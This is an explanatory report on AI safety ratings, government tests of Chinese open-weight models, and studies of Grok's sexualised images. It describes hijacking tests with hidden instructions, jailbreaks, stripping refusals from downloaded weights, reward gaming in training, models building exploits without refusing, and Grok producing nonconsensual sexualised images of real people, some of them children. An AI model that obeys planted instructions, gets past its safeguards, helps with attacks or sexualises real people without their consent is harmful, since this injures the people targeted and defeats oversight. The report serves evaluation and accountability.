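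Not answering the survey probably hurt xAI's grades more indirectly. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about how a company treats whistleblowers, and so are three of the four indicators for governance. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition, xAI's grade for governance fell from D to F and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. An unanswered survey would hurt most in those two domains, though xAI may also have become worse at both.

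The institute also wrote in 2026 that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. xAI had not answered the survey's questions about safety teams, and the anonymous tester of Grok 4 had spoken to a member of its safety staff a year earlier. The team may well have been small or had little influence, but the experts based their judgment partly on an absence of information.

Answering the survey did not guarantee a better grade. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not and scored 0.87. In governance, where answering should have helped Z.ai most, Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud got a D-.

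### Do the scores measure paperwork?

Critics can object that such scores reward companies for producing documents and answering email, so a careful company that keeps its work secret would look worse than a careless one with a good policy department. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It also cannot check their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That assumption favours companies that publish a lot, since a company can earn credit for a false claim but not for a precaution it hasn't published.

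The index uses indicators chosen to show meaningful differences between companies, and some of its evidence does not come from the companies. The current harms domain, the part of the index closest to a test of the models, includes results from safety tests by Stanford, the Center for AI Safety and others, who can run a model whether or not its developer answers a survey. xAI and Mistral got an F in this domain, so their poor overall grades are not just a penalty for silence. Answering the survey was a poor guide to the grade here. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, got a C-, while Meta, which did, got a D-.

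Even this domain measures more than how models behave. In 2026 the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one of its own reviewers said the domain does not fully represent current harm. Elsewhere, the index gives a company credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures the company's position on policy more than its safety practice.

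Wan and colleagues have a simpler defence, because they set out to measure transparency and not safety. They argue that the wide range of scores shows how much choice companies have over what they disclose, since IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list and others could disclose far more than they do. Sending in a report did not earn points by itself. Amazon acknowledged in its report that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Meta sent a report and still scored one point lower than DeepSeek.

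The objection is therefore roughly right about the Transparency Index, if readers treat it as a safety ranking, and partly right about the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment is good evidence that the panel saw little sign of adequate testing, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek did no adequate testing.

### DeepSeek answers *Nature*'s referees

DeepSeek was more forthcoming with a scientific journal. It posted its paper on R1 online in January 2025 and then submitted the work to *Nature*, which sent it to outside experts for review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer reviewed. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down wording that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. A referee, Lewis Tunstall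 of the AI company Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks.

The published version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable. It also acknowledges that anyone could weaken the public model's protections by training it further. A supplement reports how R1 did on public and in-house safety tests, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the tests also covered V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

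The paper also partly describes how DeepSeek trained R1 to be safe. The company collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a separate model that scored R1's answers. The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences, rather than on correct answers, only in the final 400, because longer use could teach the model to game them. Despite the safety training, Cisco's researchers, among others, had found R1 easy to jailbreak.

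Guo and colleagues rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That was a fairly undemanding comparison, because GPT-4o was eight months old when R1 came out and was itself easy to jailbreak, according to the figures posted under Cisco's study. Thirteen days after the *Nature* paper appeared, CAISI reported that R1-0528 was far easier to jailbreak than newer American models. Both results can be right, because a "moderate" rating depends on the models used for comparison.

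DeepSeek reported better safety, a "superior standard", when it combined R1 with what it calls its risk control system. That rating does not apply to the downloaded weights alone.

The safety tests also had limits that peer review did not remove. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a critique on the publisher's community site, calls them thorough but static, whereas real attackers will look for new ways in. The tests did include jailbreaks, but a fixed set of attacks can miss many weaknesses, as CAISI had found when it designed new hijacking attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The critique also criticizes DeepSeek for still not explaining where its training data came from.

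### What a journal can withhold

*Nature*'s referees had influence over DeepSeek because it wanted to publish in the journal, and the editors could refuse until it had dealt with the referees' comments. A survey gives no such leverage, because the scorecard appears whether or not the company answers. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), says the index aims to make safety practices comparable and so put pressure on companies' reputations. This works only on a company that cares about its grade. DeepSeek evidently cared about its standing among scientists. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* describes DeepSeek's willingness to let outside scientists examine its models as rare for an AI company.

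But a journal has this influence only over companies that choose to submit a paper, and only over what the paper contains. The referees got DeepSeek to explain R1 better, but could not get it to make the model safer, because people had been downloading the weights since January. A journal also cannot compel disclosure, as a law can, or make a company test its next model. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index panel gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, a domain that covers each company's current flagship model, so the panel apparently did not think the R1 paper had led to regular testing and publication.

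DeepSeek did not fill in the Stanford team's blank form of 100 questions, but it did respond when the team sent it draft scores for a report that would be published either way. Across all 13 companies, scores rose by almost ten points on average between the drafts and the final version. A company has a reason to correct a mistake that is about to become public, and correcting one takes much less work than compiling a full report.

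### Did the low scorers improve?

The 2025 edition of the Transparency Index was the first to include DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, so their scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Among the six companies in all three editions, the lowest scorers in 2023 gained the most. Amazon rose from 12 points to 39 by 2025, and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, with Meta falling from 54 to 31.

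Changes in the index make all these comparisons less reliable. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports for the first time and could include unpublished information. The average then fell to 41 in 2025, when the team introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged. The team also made some indicators stricter, so describing a language model as capable of "text generation", for example, no longer earns a point. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 also reflects a change in who prepared its report, since Mistral wrote its own in 2024 and the team compiled the one for 2025.

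At least some of the decline in transparency was real, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts, and no change in scoring can explain that. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4.

The AI Safety Index is steadier, with 35 of its 37 indicators in 2026 carried over from the previous edition. The two new ones cover current harms, where xAI already had an F, so they are unlikely to explain its fall. But the panel gained a member, which could have affected the results because each grade averages the opinions of a few people. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. xAI's F is 0.22 points below Alibaba Cloud's D-. DeepSeek's fall from a D to a score of 0.47 is harder to attribute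 to chance, though its V4 model came out too late for the company selection in April.

Of the low scorers, only Meta has clearly improved. It failed the first edition in 2024, according to coverage quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post on a developers' forum. By July 2026 it had a D+ and had risen from sixth place to fourth in a single edition. The institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The index may have encouraged these changes, but Meta also faced legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, and the institute noted that Meta and four other companies were publishing fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached.

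Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that Meta and even the three top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

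## US and UK government tests of newer Chinese models, December 2025 to July 2026

Government laboratories could download and test DeepSeek's next model even if the company did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published three more evaluations of Chinese models on its own and a fourth with UK AISI. Two of the four covered models from Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi assistant, and the others covered DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

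| Model | Results published | Closest American match overall | Tests of security, safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 12 December 2025 | None named | Censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5, about 8 months older | None |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 23 July 2026 | None named | Whether it refused hacking tasks |

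The first DeepSeek report covered capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship and adoption. None of the later reports covered all six, which makes it hard to track any one weakness from model to model.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the last censorship results

CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench. K2 Thinking did better on CVE-Bench, another hacking test (50.5% against 36.7%), and barely better at repairing software. It had the highest score of the seven models on a 58-problem mathematics test, but its lead over GPT-5 was 1.3 percentage points, or less than one problem.

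This time CAISI listed gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, separately from the closed American models. K2 Thinking, which is also open-weight, beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests in the table and lost only on Cybench.

K2 Thinking's answers on Chinese politics depended heavily on the language of the question. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier 12% for V3.1.

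Few people seemed to be using the model. A month after release, it had been downloaded from Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, a tenth as often as R1 had at the same age and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

The three later reports contain no censorship results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in August to ask why, since the Action Plan had told CAISI to study censorship in Chinese models. He also cited press reports that the White House had forced out two CAISI leaders since April and that CAISI had not been free to publish some of its assessments. As a member of the opposition, Khanna wanted to embarrass the administration, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the reports. The reason for it is less clear. The plan told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate",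 so CAISI may have continued testing for censorship without publishing the results.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A simple average of test scores can mislead because five extra points mean little on an easy test and a lot on a very hard one, and because not every model was run on every test. From the V4 report onwards, CAISI addressed this with item response theory, a method used in school and university exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers. CAISI treated the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions.

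The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the result depends only on the gap in capability. If the formula holds, this ratio is the same on every task.

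On CAISI's scale, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. CAISI (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek's V4 at 800, a gap of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves 95% of the time, both models would nearly always succeed despite the 460-point gap.

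The gap looks smaller in the test scores than in the "14 times" figure. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge were about five times V4's. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 81% and 74%, which puts GPT-5.5's odds at one and a half times V4's. This is partly because every benchmark contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does, which shrinks the difference in total scores.

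It may also be partly because a single number describes V4 badly. V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and fairly close in science, but far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. The formula assumes one general ability, so it can't represent such an uneven record. CAISI chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, which is reasonable, but different weights would change V4's rating, and the 28-point margin of error doesn't cover that choice.

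### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek published results for V4 on benchmarks it had selected, and on these V4 was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to make sure that it was running the model properly. A selection of scores shows where the two accounts part:

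| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

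DeepSeek's V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the two well-known public tests. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed a similar pattern two months later. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, only slightly below the older Opus 4.6, but 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

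This pattern has several possible explanations, and CAISI's results don't show which is right. The companies may have trained their models with the famous benchmarks in mind, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. The companies may have chosen to report the tests on which their models did well, as any company might. Or the unreported tests may require skills that Chinese developers have worked on less. PortBench is CAISI's own secret test, so Hartford's earlier complaint that nobody can reproduce such results applies to it. The complaint applies much less to ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, or to CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI has made public. V4 fell behind on both of those too.

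Others have given shorter estimates of the Chinese lag, mostly for hacking alone. UK AISI found in July that V4 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4. On a long simulated attack, V4 did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it. Khanna wrote in August that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report with the Select Committee, writing that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, above all cybersecurity.

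These estimates conflict less than they seem to. CAISI's eight-month figure was an average across five subjects for one model in April, while the House report mainly concerned a model Z.ai released in August that was much better at hacking. But the committees made a fair point about how people use such figures. A bank that read CAISI's estimate in May and planned its defences around it would have been underprepared by the end of the summer.

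CAISI also compared only publicly released models. American companies sometimes hold their strongest models back, so the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, could have been larger.

### Cheaper than which American model?

In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

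CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini by excluding every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only one. This is a sensible way to find a rival product, but it also excluded any model that would have made V4 look dramatically cheaper.

UK AISI instead compared V4 with Opus 4.5, its nearest match on short hacking tasks, and counted only tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a customer choosing between models, who doesn't have to buy the expensive American option. UK AISI's figure is more useful to someone worried about attackers, because it shows how far the price of a given level of hacking skill had fallen in five months.

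CAISI's comparison has a few other weaknesses. It too counted only tasks that both models solved, so it left out what customers would spend on failed tasks. It also dropped PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. The result also depends on the kind of work, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for text the model was processing for the first time, but only about a fifth as much for text it had already processed. An agent that repeatedly rereads the same long files would benefit from DeepSeek's pricing far more than a program that reads thousands of new documents once.

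### GLM-5.2 and the difference a stated motive makes

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. Z.ai had published no figures on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had already found the model about as good as leading American ones on some cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment and is not known to have taken part in CAISI's testing. CAISI did not need Z.ai's help because it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without sending questions to Z.ai's service.

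The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is also clearer about filters than NIST's 2025 announcement. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards turned off, and tested their safeguards using the versions available to the public. It ran the Chinese models without added filters throughout, because a company that downloads one gets no filters with it.

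CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was roughly level in hacking with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found it level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but closer to the seven-month-old Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

The most surprising result was that no attack succeeded against GLM-5.2 in the hijacking test. For this new private test, HijackEval, CAISI gave each model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents and hid hostile instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly available attacks in a practice round, then used the ones that worked best on each model in the real round. This is stricter than using one standard attack on every model. The test of GLM-5.2 covered four malicious tasks and three hiding places.

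CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test used only one malicious task, hidden in one place, so CAISI was right to say only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

The results on misuse were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

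CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a faulty version of the software and the official fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 never refused, though each task could run to 300 turns.

The most likely explanation, which CAISI also suggests, is that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond more to a stated bad motive than to the work itself. That gives little protection, since a competent attacker can leave out the motive. But refusing would also have hindered security staff, who build such attacks to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. To help them without helping criminals, a developer has to know something about who is asking, and the developer of a downloaded model doesn't have that information.

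GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. This is evidence of weak refusals, but it does not show that the model gave working instructions, because CAISI graded whether and how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

### Why refusals don't survive a download

A model's trained refusals are stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and keep most of those abilities. The House committees estimated the computing cost of doing this to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars.

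The developer of a closed model also has protections that don't depend on the weights. It can filter conversations, ban accounts, fix a weakness the day it learns of one, or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up all of these, because it can't recall the copies. In UK AISI's tests, V4 occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

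CAISI therefore treats its refusal results as a minimum estimate of how easily the model can be misused. They cover misuse through prompts alone, and someone willing to alter the weights can do more. Even if a model scores well, its refusals will mainly slow down casual users.

Resistance to hijacking may be the more valuable result because the victim is usually the person or company running the agent, who has no reason to remove the protection. The attacker can put text in an email but can't change the model's weights. If GLM-5.2 is harder to hijack, people who download it keep that benefit.

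### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two government bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% a week earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the change, which is too small to affect the ranking. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

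The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%, but one success shows that it can complete the attack. The network had planted weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

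K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had again turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how the public versions of those models would have responded.

The Decoder suggested that K3's hacking scores may be weak because of how it was trained. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen very few examples of it. This explanation is possible, but the test results are weak evidence for it. DeepSeek's models had also been weakest in hacking in 2025, and a developer's models might do badly at writing exploits simply because exploits are hard to write.

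It is not entirely clear how the institutes got access to K3. They can't have downloaded the weights, which were not yet public. UK AISI wrote that month that it would test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were released. The joint assessment mentions only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led the testers to run a selective set of evaluations. It does not name the host, and it contains no thanks to Moonshot or mention of contact with it.

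The simplest possibility is that the testers paid for Moonshot's service like any other customer. The service was badly overloaded, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. These problems alone could have limited the testing. The institutes may also have been reluctant to send private test material to a Chinese company's computers, which CAISI had avoided doing with GLM-5.2. But Moonshot could have given them special access, or another company could have hosted the model. There is no known request to Moonshot or help from it, so K3 belongs with the cases where the record doesn't show whether the developer cooperated.

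The meaning of the safeguard result depends on who was running the model. If the testers used Moonshot's own service, neither the model's training nor any filters Moonshot had put there stopped them. If somebody else was running the model, the result covers only the training.

The institutes published their results four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, when Moonshot could still have withheld them. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. There are no known changes to K3 between the publication and the release.

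### Did Chinese models become more secure?

In September 2025, CAISI reported hijacking DeepSeek's models in more than a third of trials on some tasks. In July 2026, none of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. There is only weak evidence that Chinese developers read the first report and fixed the problem.

The companies were different. CAISI's 2025 comparison did not include Z.ai, so there is no earlier figure to compare with GLM-5.2's. The tests also differed, with new attacks, new tasks and a new simulated office. By 2026 the public attacks had been available for some time, so any developer could have trained against them.

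The most useful comparison is in the GLM-5.2 report, for which CAISI gave several Chinese models the same tests. GLM-5.2 did better than the others, which suggests that its developer had done better than its Chinese competitors, not that Chinese models in general had become secure. CAISI could learn whether DeepSeek had improved by running R1 through HijackEval or V4 through the 2025 tests, but it has not published results for either.

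Z.ai did not explain the results and had not reported any security tests of its own. It may have deliberately worked on resistance to hijacking, since businesses want agents they can trust with their email. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. That accusation is unproven. If it is true, GLM-5.2 might have picked up some of those models' caution along with their skills, but this is speculation.

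On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For that reason, Axios reported, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released the weights.

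The delay came a month after CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits, and it addressed a related concern. But Z.ai's stated reason was the new model's ability, which was enough to justify the delay even without CAISI's report.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later used simple techniques to get past the extra controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for keeping such models closed, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence.

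There is less dispute about what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI assessed it on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice GLM-5.2's ability to develop attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

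Moonshot made the change that best fits the institutes' findings. On 24 October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, so Moonshot had slowed the growth in hacking ability but not reversed it.

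This is a better remedy for a downloadable model than more refusals would have been, because someone who strips out the refusals would still have to teach the model the skills it never learned, which takes more work. The change came three months after the joint assessment of K3 and dealt with the same danger.

But Moonshot is not reported to have mentioned either institute, and it had another obvious motive. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised to release the weights by 4 November. Outsiders can use the weights to measure how well K3.1 Pro hacks, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered version it used for comparison.

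## Investigations of Grok's sexualised images, from January 2026

Around the new year of 2026, Grok was posting its images on X, where outsiders could collect and count them. Nobody outside xAI could download the image generator and test it, as anyone can with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

xAI had launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and videos from typed requests, during 2025. It included a "spicy mode" for adult content, Fortune (2026) reported. In December, all users got tools for generating and editing images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes. A user could reply to someone else's photo, mention Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread. Grok typically refused to make nudes but agreed to put the people in photographs into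 revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Many of the images showed real women whom users had asked Grok to undress, and some showed children.

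The people in the photos had often not asked for the images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures include posts that only asked Grok a question, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

### Four counts of Grok's public images

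Four groups or individuals measured the images separately, each with its own definition.

| Who counted | When Grok posted the images | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Not given | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
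| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children |

AI Forensics is a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. Bouchaud, its researcher, collected the images on 2 January and used one of Google's Gemini models to label whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud then checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions, though a check of that size could miss an error of almost 10 percentage points in either direction. Bouchaud did not claim that the results applied to images outside the collection.

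Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but this figure covers all kinds of images, not only sexualised ones. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and identified 30, or 0.15% of the whole collection, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young.

The independent deepfake researcher Oh made the earliest comparison between Grok and other sources of such material. The other leading websites for it together produced 79 similar images an hour, according to TechSpot, so Grok was producing about 85 times as many. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published her count on 7 January.

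The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, produced the most widely quoted estimate, which was almost two million sexualised images of women, according to Newswav. CCDH had been in a legal fight with Musk since 2023 and campaigns for tougher regulation of platforms, so a separate estimate by The New York Times, which used a different sample and different software, is a useful check. The newspaper estimated 1.8 million for a period two days shorter.

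### From 20,000 images to three million

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days. It classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, with the help of an AI tool, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table that readers can use to repeat the calculation.

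The sexualised share of the sample was

12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975%

CCDH applied that share to all the images and got 3,002,712, which implies a more exact total of about 4,621,000 images. Put another way, each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X. The 101 images of children therefore stood for

101 × 231.07 ≈ 23,338

The larger estimate has a small sampling error. In a random sample of 20,000 images, a share of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its sampling error is proportionally much larger, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

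Classifier errors could matter more than sampling error. CCDH's tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that are flagged). At the extremes, a tool with that score could flag every sexualised image but have about 10% of its flags be false alarms, or raise no false alarms but miss about 10% of sexualised images. Even with a perfect sample, the true total could therefore be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million.

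The score also doesn't measure how well CCDH judged age, which is hard to tell from an altered picture. If Bouchaud's rate of 0.15% had held throughout CCDH's period, the total for children would have been about 7,000 instead of 23,000. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because most of Bouchaud's images came from before the surge and CCDH also counted sexual poses. Still, the difference suggests that the total for children is considerably less certain than the overall total.

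CCDH's broad definition of sexualised images covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total includes invented people and anyone who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. The total therefore does not measure how many people Grok undressed without their consent.

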